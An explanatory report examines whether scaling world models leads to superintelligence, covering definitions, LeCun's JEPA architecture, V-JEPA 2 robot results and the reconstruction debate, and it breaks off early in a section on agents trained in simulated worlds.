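# Whether scaling world models leads to superintelligence

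## What world models are and what the prediction claims

A world model is a machine-learning system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Engineers use world models to train robots, simulate rare events for self-driving cars and generate scenes that a person can walk around in. Some researchers and companies expect that training world models on ever more video, simulation and robot data will produce general intelligence, and then intelligence beyond any human's. This prediction is hard to assess as a single statement because people use "world model" for very different systems, and because it combines several claims, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

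### The definition, and a falling glass

The exact definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) learns by acting and collecting rewards. At time t the environment is in some state sₜ, a complete description of it at that moment: every object, position and velocity. The agent takes an action aₜ. A world model is a learned probability distribution over what comes next:

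P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) adds a term for the particular environment, because a general-purpose agent has to work in many kitchens and offices that share the same physics but differ in layout. A world model is a neural network that learns regularities from recorded examples, unlike a hand-written physics engine, which computes next states from laws its programmers supplied.

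An agent receives observations, such as camera frames, that show only part of the state. A glass hidden behind a jug is part of the state even though it doesn't appear in the frame. Working systems therefore often predict from the history of observations and actions rather than the latest frame alone.

Suppose someone firmly pushes a drinking glass near the edge of a 75 cm high table above a tiled floor. A world model predicts a 95% chance that the glass falls and an 80% chance that it breaks if it falls, so the overall chance that it falls and breaks is 76%. (These percentages are invented for illustration.) To make this prediction, the model has to produce a rollout, a sequence of future states in which it predicts each state from the one before. The fall lasts about 0.4 seconds, or roughly nine frames of video at 24 frames per second, and a mistake in an early frame carries over into the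 later ones.

To plan, the agent runs a rollout for each action it might take and compares the results. If it leaves the glass alone, a passing elbow might knock it off 5% of the time, which gives a 4% chance of breakage. If it slides the glass to the middle of the table, the chance drops below 1%. An agent that wants the glass whole will slide it. That preference comes from a reward function, separate from the world model, that scores outcomes. An agent with the opposite preference could use the same three forecasts to choose the push. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes this separation as a main advantage of the approach, because an agent can learn once how its surroundings behave and reuse that knowledge for new goals, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would have to start over.

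Counterfactual questions, such as whether a glass that broke on tiles would have broken on carpet, are harder. Suppose half of all glasses are thin and half are thick. Thin glasses always break on tiles and break 40% of the time on carpet, while thick glasses break 60% of the time on tiles and never on carpet. If we know nothing about a glass, the chance that it would break on carpet is 20%. But this glass broke on tiles, which raises the chance that it is thin to 62.5% (by Bayes' rule) and the chance that it would have broken on carpet to 25%. To answer correctly, the model has to infer the hidden facts of the case from what happened, hold those facts fixed, change one thing and predict the outcome again.

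Oh explains these differences using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking, which runs from association (what does seeing X suggest about Y?) through intervention (what if I do X?) to counterfactuals (what if I had acted differently?). The formula above belongs to the intervention level only if the model has learned what actions cause. A network trained on a lot of home video may learn that glasses tend to fall when a cat is on the table without learning whether the cat makes them fall.

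### From Craik to the 2018 revival

The idea is older than artificial intelligence. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. According to Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, early AI researchers built such models by hand, following Craik's proposal. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, could answer questions about blocks on an imaginary tabletop, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Hand-built models never worked well in more realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, saying that "the world is its own best model", by which he meant that a robot that can keep looking at its surroundings does not need a copy of them.

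Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990. He proposed training a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, to predict what an agent will observe, and then training the agent on those predictions. He returned to the idea in a 2018 paper with David Ha, to which Fortune (2026) traces many of today's efforts. Their system compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers and learned how that list changes over time. In one experiment, an agent practised dodging fireballs entirely inside the model's predictions and could then do it in the actual game. Compression, prediction, and practice inside the predictions are most of the ingredients of current systems. The biggest change since then is the amount of data and computing power.

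### Three families, by what they output

Current world models differ most plainly in what comes out of them.

| Family | Output for the falling glass | Examples | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Video frames of the glass tipping, dropping and shattering | Google DeepMind's Genie 3, video generators | Internet video, which is plentiful |
| Latent representations | A compressed set of numbers that stands for "glass on floor, broken" | Meta's V-JEPA 2 | Video with some regions masked out |
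| Explicit 3D scenes | Shapes and positions that a physics engine can compute with | World Labs' Marble | 3D data, which is scarce |

The division between pixels and explicit scenes follows *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) from World Labs, the company Fei-Fei Li co-founded. World Labs calls a model that outputs pixels a renderer, and a model that outputs the state of a scene a simulator. A renderer produces what a viewer would see. The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* gives the example of a simulated shop in which the aisle on screen is convincing but the neighbouring aisles do not exist. A simulator has to get the geometry right even where no one is looking, which makes it more useful for training a robot and much harder to build.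 World Labs says 3D data with explicit geometry and physical annotations is orders of magnitude scarcer than the video used to train renderers. This is a problem for improving world models mainly through scale, because the most abundant data trains the family of models with the weakest guarantee of physical accuracy.

World Labs' taxonomy has a third category, the planner, which outputs actions. In Zhu's terms a planner is a policy, a rule for choosing what to do next, and it need not contain an explicit forecast. The taxonomy has no separate category for latent models, although one of the best-known research programmes in the field depends on them. Zhu does list them separately, as models that predict in a learned, compressed space rather than in the space of observations. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of the start-up AMI Labs, favours a version called joint-embedding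 prediction. Jiang (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese adaptation of an English-language feature on the rival approaches, reports his reasoning with the same glass. A person who imagines it hitting the floor does not work out where each splinter and drop of water will land, and a machine should not have to either. However, nobody can tell whether a latent prediction is right just by looking at it. Jiang also reports the view of Randall Balestriero, who has built such models with LeCun, that the largest unknown is how to tell whether the abstractions are useful.

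The families overlap. Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that mines diamonds in the game Minecraft, learns from pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space. Marble outputs both a visual scene and the collision surfaces that a physics engine needs. World Labs expects rendering, simulating and planning to merge in one model. It argues that a system that can model how a cup sits on a table should be able to draw the cup, predict the effect of a push and guide a hand to pick it up. The company also calls simulation the most consequential of the three functions, but it sells simulators, so its ranking deserves some caution. It has acted on its prediction that the functions will merge by building a newer model, Atlas, which its *Research & Insights* page (2026) presents as an "omni world model".

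### An elastic term

World Labs complains that the term "world model" is used for a video generator with beautiful but impossible flames, a language model that improvises a game, and a physics engine that computes combustion. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that LeCun has called the term a buzzword. He uses it more narrowly, for something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Several celebrated products hardly meet that standard. Jiang describes Marble as essentially a 3D video generator and Genie 3 as a video-game simulator, and reserves the term for a mechanism inside an agent that the agent consults before it acts.

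Jiang calls the definition of "world model" extremely elastic and reports an objection from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, that the term has come to stand for whatever present AI systems lack. She worries that the field will use it as a label for everything that separates those systems from general intelligence. If "world model" means "the missing ingredient", then the claim that world models will bring general intelligence is true by definition, not a forecast.

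Mitchell takes the underlying idea seriously. In Mitchell (2023), *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, she counts rich internal models among the crucial things that people have and AI systems seem to lack. To address the vagueness, she proposes in Mitchell (2025), *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, to ask which questions a given model can answer, and she borrows a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas. At the bottom is a look-up table, which returns only stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows tomorrow's positions but not what would happen if the Sun were heavier. A gravitational simulator can answer that too. On this scale, a learned model that convincingly continues a video of a falling glass may be comparable to the orrery. The test of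 whether it is comparable to the simulator is to change the floor and check whether it still predicts correctly what happens to the glass.

### Language models, scaling and the two thresholds

The main alternative to the world model is the language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train it first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A vision-language model also takes images or video as input and answers in text. Neither is trained specifically to predict physical states. But text often describes actions and their consequences, and a network that can finish the sentence "she pushed the glass off the table and it..." has learned something about what happens when a glass falls. Researchers call knowledge picked up this way an implicit world model, and they disagree about how coherent these models are.

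Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and computing power while keeping the method roughly the same. This strategy produced today's language models, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that it is about to stop working for them. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. It also estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a further factor of three each year. Only the fourfold growth is scaling in the strict sense. When a new world model outperforms an older one, some of the gain usually comes from changes in method, and a forecast based on scale alone cannot count that part.

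Scaling is supposed to reach two thresholds. The first, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the ability to do the full range of human cognitive tasks at about human level. The second, superintelligence, is ability well beyond the best humans across nearly all of those tasks. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence more strictly, as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They treat getting from AGI to superintelligence as a separate problem with its own possible bottlenecks.

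### Four claims that can fail separately

The prediction that scaling world models leads to superintelligence is a chain:

1. More scale makes world models predict better.
2. Better prediction brings physical and spatial understanding.
3. That understanding transfers to general capability.
4. General capability goes on to exceed the human level.

Improvement in prediction is the easiest of these to measure. Researchers can hold back some recordings, train models of several sizes on the rest, and check whether larger models predict the held-back recordings with less error. Progress could still stall if the right data runs out, as it might for explicit 3D scenes. Error could also fall on familiar footage but stay high for objects that are heavier, faster or differently combined than those in training.

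Better prediction may not bring understanding, because a system can predict well in many ways without grasping what is going on. Mitchell describes a system that seemed to have learned to play the Atari game Breakout well. When researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels, which would hardly affect a human player, its performance collapsed. It had learned patterns of pixels without forming a general concept of a paddle. A pixel-based world model could fail in a similar way on a larger scale, since its training rewards frames that look right and barely penalizes most physical errors in the background of a video.

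It is an open question whether a model that understands space and matter would be any better at contract law or algebra as a result. Advocates think so, because both kinds of work involve cause and effect. According to Transformer, they suspect that language models need a better model of cause and effect to carry out long tasks reliably, such as launching a product in a new market. But Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, says in an interview excerpted by MIT News that the idea of a single world model in the brain is a misconception, and that people run many different models depending on the task. If he is right, skill at predicting how a glass falls may not carry over to other tasks. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles but, as Transformer points out, it cannot write an article.

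Going from human-level AI to superintelligence raises difficulties that have little to do with video or robots. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether progress will level off near human ability or continue well beyond it. Much depends on returns to computing power. If each equal gain in capability requires several times more computing power than the last, progress will be slow even while budgets grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: further scaling, new paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. World models could contribute to any of these, but the prediction in its pure form would be right only if further scaling were enough.

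A chain of claims like this can be unlikely to hold even when each claim is likely. Someone who gives each of the four claims an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole chain about 41%. That figure covers only this route to superintelligence, so the chance that it arrives by some route could be much higher.

### Sufficient, necessary or fastest

Many disputes about world models are between people defending different claims, of which there are three main ones, and none implies either of the others. One is that scaling world models is sufficient for superintelligence, with no other major ingredient needed. Another is that world models are necessary for superintelligence. The third is that they are the fastest route to it, ahead of language models and every other approach.

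World Labs describes the field's "big bet" that a rich enough model of the world is all an agent needs to see worlds, build them and act in them. This comes close to claiming that world models are sufficient for superintelligence, but does not go that far. According to Jiang, Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer 4, believes that a system able to represent the rules by which the world works would already be very near AGI. Jiang reports that Hafner also thinks the framework for robotics is in place and now mostly needs data, computing power and refinement. Tenenbaum doubts that enlarging world models alone will reproduce the richness of human thought, which includes reasoning about other minds. Mitchell expects real gains from world models but says that much else is needed, including metacognition, a system's awareness of what it does and does not know.

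LeCun argues that world models are necessary, though he is often taken for the leading believer that they are sufficient. In Jiang's account, he regards the world model as a key component of an intelligent system, not the whole of it. In Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, Angjoo Kanazawa of the University of California, Berkeley makes the more specific necessity claim that AGI is impossible until a system can take in a continuous stream of input and update its understanding as it goes. Brooks is the classic dissenter from the necessity view. Suwandi takes the opposite side from Brooks in *No World Model, No General AI*, but concedes that the success of agents trained without any explicit model strongly supports Brooks's position.

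How soon an approach reaches AGI is a separate question from whether it is sufficient to get there. Transformer raises the possibility that language models will reach AGI before any of the alternatives matures, even if world models would have been sufficient given another decade. LeCun's often-repeated statement that scaling language models will not by itself produce human-level AI is about sufficiency. Citing the latest achievements of language models in response only addresses speed, unless those achievements came from scaling alone.

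Whether world models are necessary for general intelligence also depends on how broadly the term is defined. Kanazawa, who thinks AGI requires continuous updating, also says that language models already have a very good world model, though nobody quite understands how it works. If that kind of implicit model counts, world models could be necessary for general intelligence without anyone needing to train one on video.

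## The case that intelligence must be learned from the physical world

Yann LeCun makes the best-known case for world models. He considers language models useful but thinks they will never reach human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little information about the world to learn it from, that an agent has to predict the consequences of its own actions, and that generating every pixel wastes a model's capacity on unpredictable detail. His argument mainly supports building world models differently rather than making them bigger.

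### Text, actions and pixels

Speaking in Paris in July 2026, LeCun said that there are no fully self-driving cars or domestic robots, and that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his explanation that a language model knows the world only through text, or through images converted into tokens and mixed with text. He expects language models to become more useful, especially for writing code. But in remarks to Wired, repeated in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". The lack of household robots suggests that current systems are missing something, but it doesn't show that they are missing video, since robots also lack good hands and data about touch.

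LeCun's definition of a world model, as Brown University (2026) reports it, matches the formula in the previous section. He values such a model because an agent can plan with it. He says language models only mimic the structure of human language, so he would presumably not count a fluent written plan as a forecast of what would happen if someone carried it out.

A language model predicts the next word by scoring every entry in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, but no model could score every possible video frame. Even for a colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible versions has more than 473,000 digits. LeCun gives the example of a camera panning across a room, where the model cannot predict what will come into view. If training penalizes the squared difference from the real frame, the best prediction is the average of all the possibilities, which is a blur. When a shard of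 glass is equally likely to slide left or right, the frame with the lowest expected error shows a faint shard on both sides.

Current video generators mostly avoid the blur by using diffusion, a method that learns to produce one plausible outcome instead of the average. The remaining objection is that predicting every pixel wastes capacity. If a glass covers 20 by 20 pixels of that small frame, it makes up 0.6% of the picture, and an error measured over all the pixels gives nearly all its weight to the rest.

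LeCun's proposed remedy is a new architecture. According to The Next Web, he left Meta because the company had committed itself to catching up on language models, believing that scale alone would produce human-level AI. He disagrees, and nothing in his argument suggests that he would accept that belief for video generators. He also rejects the term AGI, because he considers human intelligence itself specialized, and prefers "advanced machine intelligence", which gave AMI Labs its name.

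### Counting the bytes

LeCun's most quoted argument compares a child with a language model. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. Each optic nerve has roughly a million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the two nerves together carry 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The public text of the internet also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. So a small child has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text.

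The inputs to LeCun's calculation have changed. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an earlier version that assumed ten bytes a second per fibre, giving the child 10¹⁵ bytes against only 10¹³ bytes of text. Those rounded figures put the child about 100 times ahead, though LeCun gave the lead as 50 times. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a version with one million bytes a second for the optic nerve, which gives the child about 6 × 10¹³ bytes. The child's lead has therefore shrunk to a rough tie, while LeCun still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. The contrast between four years and 400,000 years is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it reflects how slowly people read, and a data centre can process the same text in months.

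A bigger problem is that the number of bytes doesn't measure the amount of information. By this method, a child who stares at a blank ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, about as much as 12,000 novels. The optic nerves carry an estimated 1 to 10 megabits of information a second, which would put the four-year total between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes. Xing, Deng and colleagues object in *Critiques of World Models* (2025) that video is highly redundant and low in meaning for its size.

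According to Le's notes, LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. The system learns by predicting one part of its input from another, which is possible only if the parts depend on each other. Pure noise has the maximum information per byte, but a system can't learn anything from it. This is a good answer to the charge that redundant data is useless, but it doesn't justify comparing total amounts of data, because a second hour of looking at a ceiling still adds almost nothing to the first.

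Text, by contrast, is compact because people have already distilled it. "Glass breaks more easily on tile than on carpet" takes under 50 bytes. Watching one glass fall for 0.4 seconds takes 800,000 bytes by LeCun's count, and a learner would need to see many falls on both surfaces to learn the same thing. Xing and colleagues add that text covers things no camera records, such as justice and regret, and that it documents discoveries and engineering failures. They note that models trained on text can write software and solve olympiad mathematics, while models trained on vision and movement alone have mostly been good at navigation and handling objects. But people rarely write down what everyone already knows how to do, like carrying a full tray through a door. Xing himself makes a similar point when he says that nobody learns to swim from theory.

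People blind from birth are the best test of whether intelligence depends on visual data. They reason normally, although they lack nearly all of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes. A commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any chart comparing AI training data with human sensory data should include blind and deafblind people, and count the images used to train frontier models as well as their text. A defender of LeCun can reply that blind children still touch, hear and move, and constantly learn what their actions cause. That is reasonable, but it replaces the argument from bandwidth with one about acting on the world.

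Children also learn to talk from far fewer words than language models are trained on, which favours LeCun. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child hears at most about 105 million words by the age of four, assuming a very generous 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. A language model trained on 10¹³ tokens has had roughly 100,000 times more. Something other than text must make up the difference. Vision cannot be most of it, because blind children also learn to talk from a comparable number of words. Touch, movement, evolved brain structure and a better learning method are candidates, and only some of them support training machines on video.

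### How a joint-embedding architecture works

LeCun proposed his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in 2022. An embedding is another name for a latent representation. In the version that includes actions, one training step goes as follows:

1. An encoder E turns the current frame oₜ into a list of numbers, zₜ = E(oₜ).
2. A second encoder, either the same network or a slowly changing copy of it, turns the next frame into zₜ₊₁.
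3. A predictor P takes zₜ and the action aₜ and outputs a guess, ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ).
4. The loss is the distance between the guess and the target, for example ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², and training adjusts the networks to reduce it.

The model never reconstructs the frame. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the result as a latent that keeps what helps predict another latent and drops what is unpredictable. The compression can be large. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an encoder reduces an image from 150,528 values to about 1,024.

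A toy example shows why unpredictable detail disappears from the latent. Suppose the latent for a falling glass has two numbers, one for its height and one for the direction of the splash, which is +1 or −1 at random. The predictor estimates the height with a squared error of 0.01. Its best prediction for the splash is 0, which gives a squared error of 1. If the encoder stops recording the splash, the loss falls from 1.01 to 0.01.

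But if the encoder also stops recording the height, the loss falls to zero. The encoder can output the same constant for every frame and the predictor can repeat it, so the predictions are perfect but contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. Training to reduce the loss removes the noise, but it will also remove everything else unless something prevents it.

There are several ways to prevent it. Meta's video models use a second encoder whose weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) are a moving average of the first encoder's weights. Training adjusts the first encoder to match the second but never adjusts the second directly, so the two cannot quickly converge on a constant output. This works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not in general minimize any well-defined objective, which makes it hard to analyse.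 Other researchers freeze an already trained encoder. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) finds that a small frozen encoder that needs little computing power can supply the targets, and gives better accuracy than the moving average for the same amount of computation.

Maes and colleagues prefer to add a penalty, SIGReg, which measures how far a batch of latents is from a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the latents onto 1,024 random lines and tests whether the points on each line form a bell curve. (By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections match the target's on every possible line, the whole cloud matches the target.) A collapsed encoder puts all its points in one place, so they form a spike on every line and the penalty is large. The full loss is the prediction error plus 0.1 times this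 penalty.

The system plans by searching over sequences of actions. A person gives it a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate, and the encoder turns this picture and the current camera view into latents. The system then draws many sequences at random, runs a rollout for each, and measures how far each final latent is from the goal latent. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times, a procedure called the cross-entropy method. It carries out only the first action or first few, then takes a new camera view and searches again, so prediction errors have less time to build up.

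### V-JEPA 2, from a million hours of video to a robot arm

The main public test of the approach is V-JEPA 2, which Meta's research laboratory built while LeCun was there. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained it in two stages. First, an encoder of up to 1 billion parameters learned from more than 1 million hours of internet video, with no record of actions, by predicting the latents of hidden patches. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of video from a robot arm, along with the position of its gripper in each frame. The result was V-JEPA 2-AC, the action-conditioned version, which is a world model in the exact sense.

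In the robot experiments, the encoder's latent for one frame has 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000, while the frame itself has fewer than 200,000 colour values. The encoder therefore doesn't save space as the textbook example suggests, and any abstraction comes from what training leads it to keep.

To measure the effect of scale, the researchers averaged accuracy over six tests of recognizing actions and objects. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos added 1.0 percentage point, a small gain for eleven times as much data. Going from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5 points, and longer training added 0.8. Longer clips and higher resolution brought the average to 88.2%, for a total gain of 4.0 points over the starting model, which cut the error rate by about a quarter. In a separate comparison on one YouTube collection, selecting better scenes added 1.4 points, more than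 the elevenfold increase in data did.

The model's predictions of what people would do next improved more. On recordings of people cooking, the model had to name an action one second before it began, and it succeeded if the right answer was among its five best guesses. The score rose from 32.7 for the smallest encoder to 38.0 for the largest, and to 39.7 at higher resolution. The best earlier system, which used a language model of 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6. Assran and colleagues describe the improvement with size as linear, but they base this on only three sizes, the largest about three times the smallest. Accuracy also fell when the model had to predict further ahead.

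The researchers then ran V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded demonstrations, and an adapted version of Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator. They ran ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
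| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | – | – |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | – | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

The speed difference is as important as the success rates. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action after testing 8,000 candidates, while Cosmos took four minutes to test 800, so Cosmos was about 150 times slower per candidate. This supports LeCun's claim that generating images is a wasteful way to plan. The success rates are weaker evidence. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, and the laboratory that ran Cosmos was a rival that knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

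People also did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps (the object in the gripper, then the object near its destination) and fixed how long the robot spent on each. Without these pictures, the system would have to plan further ahead. Prediction errors accumulate over longer plans, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

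These results weaken the simplest reading of the byte argument. A million hours of video is more than 60 times what a four-year-old has seen while awake, yet the model failed in three out of four attempts to grasp a box. LeCun can answer that the encoder is tiny next to a brain, that its video was low-resolution and that it never acted while learning. These points are true, but they mean that the amount of visual data was not the bottleneck.

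### The 2026 successors

V-JEPA 2.1, by Lorenzo Mur-Labadia, LeCun and colleagues, is the direct successor to V-JEPA 2. Its subtitle refers to "dense features", which are useful representations of each small patch of a scene as well as of the whole clip. A robot gripper needs this detail because it can drop a cup if it misses the rim by a centimetre.

LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters. Maes and colleagues trained it from raw pixels on a single graphics processor in a few hours, using only the prediction loss and the SIGReg penalty. The closest earlier method needed seven loss terms and was unstable. LeWorldModel's success rate was 18% higher than that method's on a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. It also planned up to 48 times faster than a world model built on a large frozen encoder, because it represents each frame with about 200 times fewer tokens. The test environments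 were simple simulations, including a two-jointed arm and a pair of rooms. LeWorldModel shows that JEPA training can be stable with little compute, but a model this small is little evidence of what happens at scale.

*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) warns that researchers choose between latent models by how well they predict the next latent, although planning requires long rollouts with no true latent to correct them after the first step. Prediction loss is also hard to compare across models because the scale of the latents differs between models. Halving every number in the latent cuts the squared error to a quarter without improving the predictions.

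*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* tested navigation tasks in which the obvious direction is wrong, such as reaching a goal behind a wall with a distant door. Planners that minimized a distance or value score in latent space succeeded at most 26.5% of the time. Planning through intermediate waypoints raised the success rate to between 78.8% and 92.7%. The learned representation was usable, but the first planners failed because they treated nearness in latent space as progress towards the goal.

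### The dispute over reconstruction

Eric Xing, president of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, agrees with LeCun that agents need world models but thinks JEPA is wrong to remove the decoder, a network that turns the predicted latent back into an observation. Xing and colleagues want to keep the decoder so that training can compare the prediction with what the camera recorded.

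They prove that a constant encoder minimizes latent loss, but that with a decoder, some other solution always does better if the data contains at least two different outcomes. They also argue that latent loss is a "loose surrogate" for agreement with observation. Given a good encoder and decoder, a nearly correct frame implies a nearly correct latent, but the reverse isn't guaranteed. If the encoder gives a cracked glass and an intact one the same latent, the model's predictions can be perfect in latent space and still miss the crack.

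They add that JEPA shares the weakness LeCun sees in language models, which accumulate errors because they produce output one step at a time. A JEPA rollout also feeds each prediction into the next. In its basic form, the predictor gives a single answer with no measure of uncertainty. If a glass breaks half the time and the latent records whether it is broken, the predictor's best answer is "half broken", so the averaging problem now occurs in latents instead of pixels. Researchers can add a random input to the predictor to allow for several outcomes, but the systems described above do not have one.

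The JEPA side has a good answer on collapse. SIGReg comes with a mathematical guarantee against it and has only one setting that matters, which weakens the complaint by Xing and colleagues that such regularizers are hard to tune and understand. On anchoring, the JEPA side answers that the design is meant to lose information. *World Models, Architectures, and the Next Phase of AI* (bayesiansapien, 2026) summarizes Ken Huang's account of a March 2026 debate between LeCun and Xing. In that account, the JEPA side argued that the encoder must learn to discard what cannot be predicted, while Xing's side defended the decoder as a guardrail.

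But preventing collapse does not ensure that the latent contains anything useful. If every training video had a running clock in the corner, an encoder could satisfy both terms of the loss by recording the time and ignoring the glass, because the clock is varied and perfectly predictable. A decoder would force the model to account for the glass, but also for every blade of grass outside the window. Xing and colleagues prove that a decoder rules out the constant solution, but not that training will find a solution that is good for planning. Neither loss measures what matters for a task, so each side has to rely on experiments.

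Experiments so far don't settle whether JEPA is better than reconstruction. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) examined the question in a setting where the true state was known, and reached no general conclusion for JEPA or against reconstruction. In robotics, animajumdar argues in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* that predicting frames is a clear task with standard measures of success, whereas "predict what is predictable" only partly specifies the task. modanesh, in *What Should a Robot Dream About?*, leans towards LeCun's position but concedes that the most capable robot world models of 2026 are video models. Their success counts against the view that reconstruction is nearly a dead end, though it may partly reflect greater funding for video generation.

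Xing's team has also built a system that others can test. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that PAN 2, released on 11 November with its weights and code, predicts changes in a latent representation and then reconstructs the video, so that people can check its predictions against what really happens. An earlier paper, *PAN* (2025), suggests that a fair comparison would measure whether a model simulates an action correctly, stays coherent over many steps and helps an agent make better decisions, not just whether its video looks good.

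### What AMI Labs has shown

AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded in Paris after leaving Meta in November 2025, is the largest bet on his approach. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* observed at the time that it had no product or research results. The closest it had to a result was VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter vision-language model that LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published in December 2025. VL-JEPA reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This saving is useful, but it does not show whether the approach can lead to human-level intelligence.

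The company says it wants to build systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan, starting with industrial customers that have a lot of data. LeCun also describes a "universal world model" as the basis for general intelligence but gives no date for it. He says AMI's video models can already detect impossible events on screen. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from his circle in late May support the JEPA training target but show that current models remain brittle.

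In August 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch was still forecasting when AMI would release its first public product or model, and noted that LeCun had indicated there might be no product for about five years. It ranked AMI last on every measure among the new billion-dollar AI laboratories it compared, but admitted that its confidence in language models may have influenced the ranking. In September, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, named AMI as a leading example of secrecy in the field.

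The main public evidence for LeCun's architecture still comes from Meta and university researchers, and it involves fairly small models, with about 1 billion parameters in V-JEPA 2's encoder and 1.6 billion in VL-JEPA. AMI, a young research company, could have good results that it has chosen not to publish. Nobody outside AMI can yet tell whether a JEPA many times larger would plan over minutes instead of seconds, or do so without a person supplying pictures of the steps.

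## The case that agents trained in simulated worlds become general

LeCun wants agents to have an internal world model that they consult before acting. Google DeepMind and the start-up Odyssey also want agents to practise inside world models. They argue that an agent becomes general by practising in many different worlds, and that only a machine can generate enough of them. The argument works only if the generated worlds are accurate enough to learn from and the skills carry over to places the agent has never seen.

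### An unlimited curriculum and a higher ceiling

In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of training tasks that get harder as the learner improves. Games have supplied many of these tasks, but people have to build each game by hand. Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a way around this limit because the model could turn one picture into a 3D world for a person or an agent to play in. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) calls world models a key stepping stone to AGI because they let developers train agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments.

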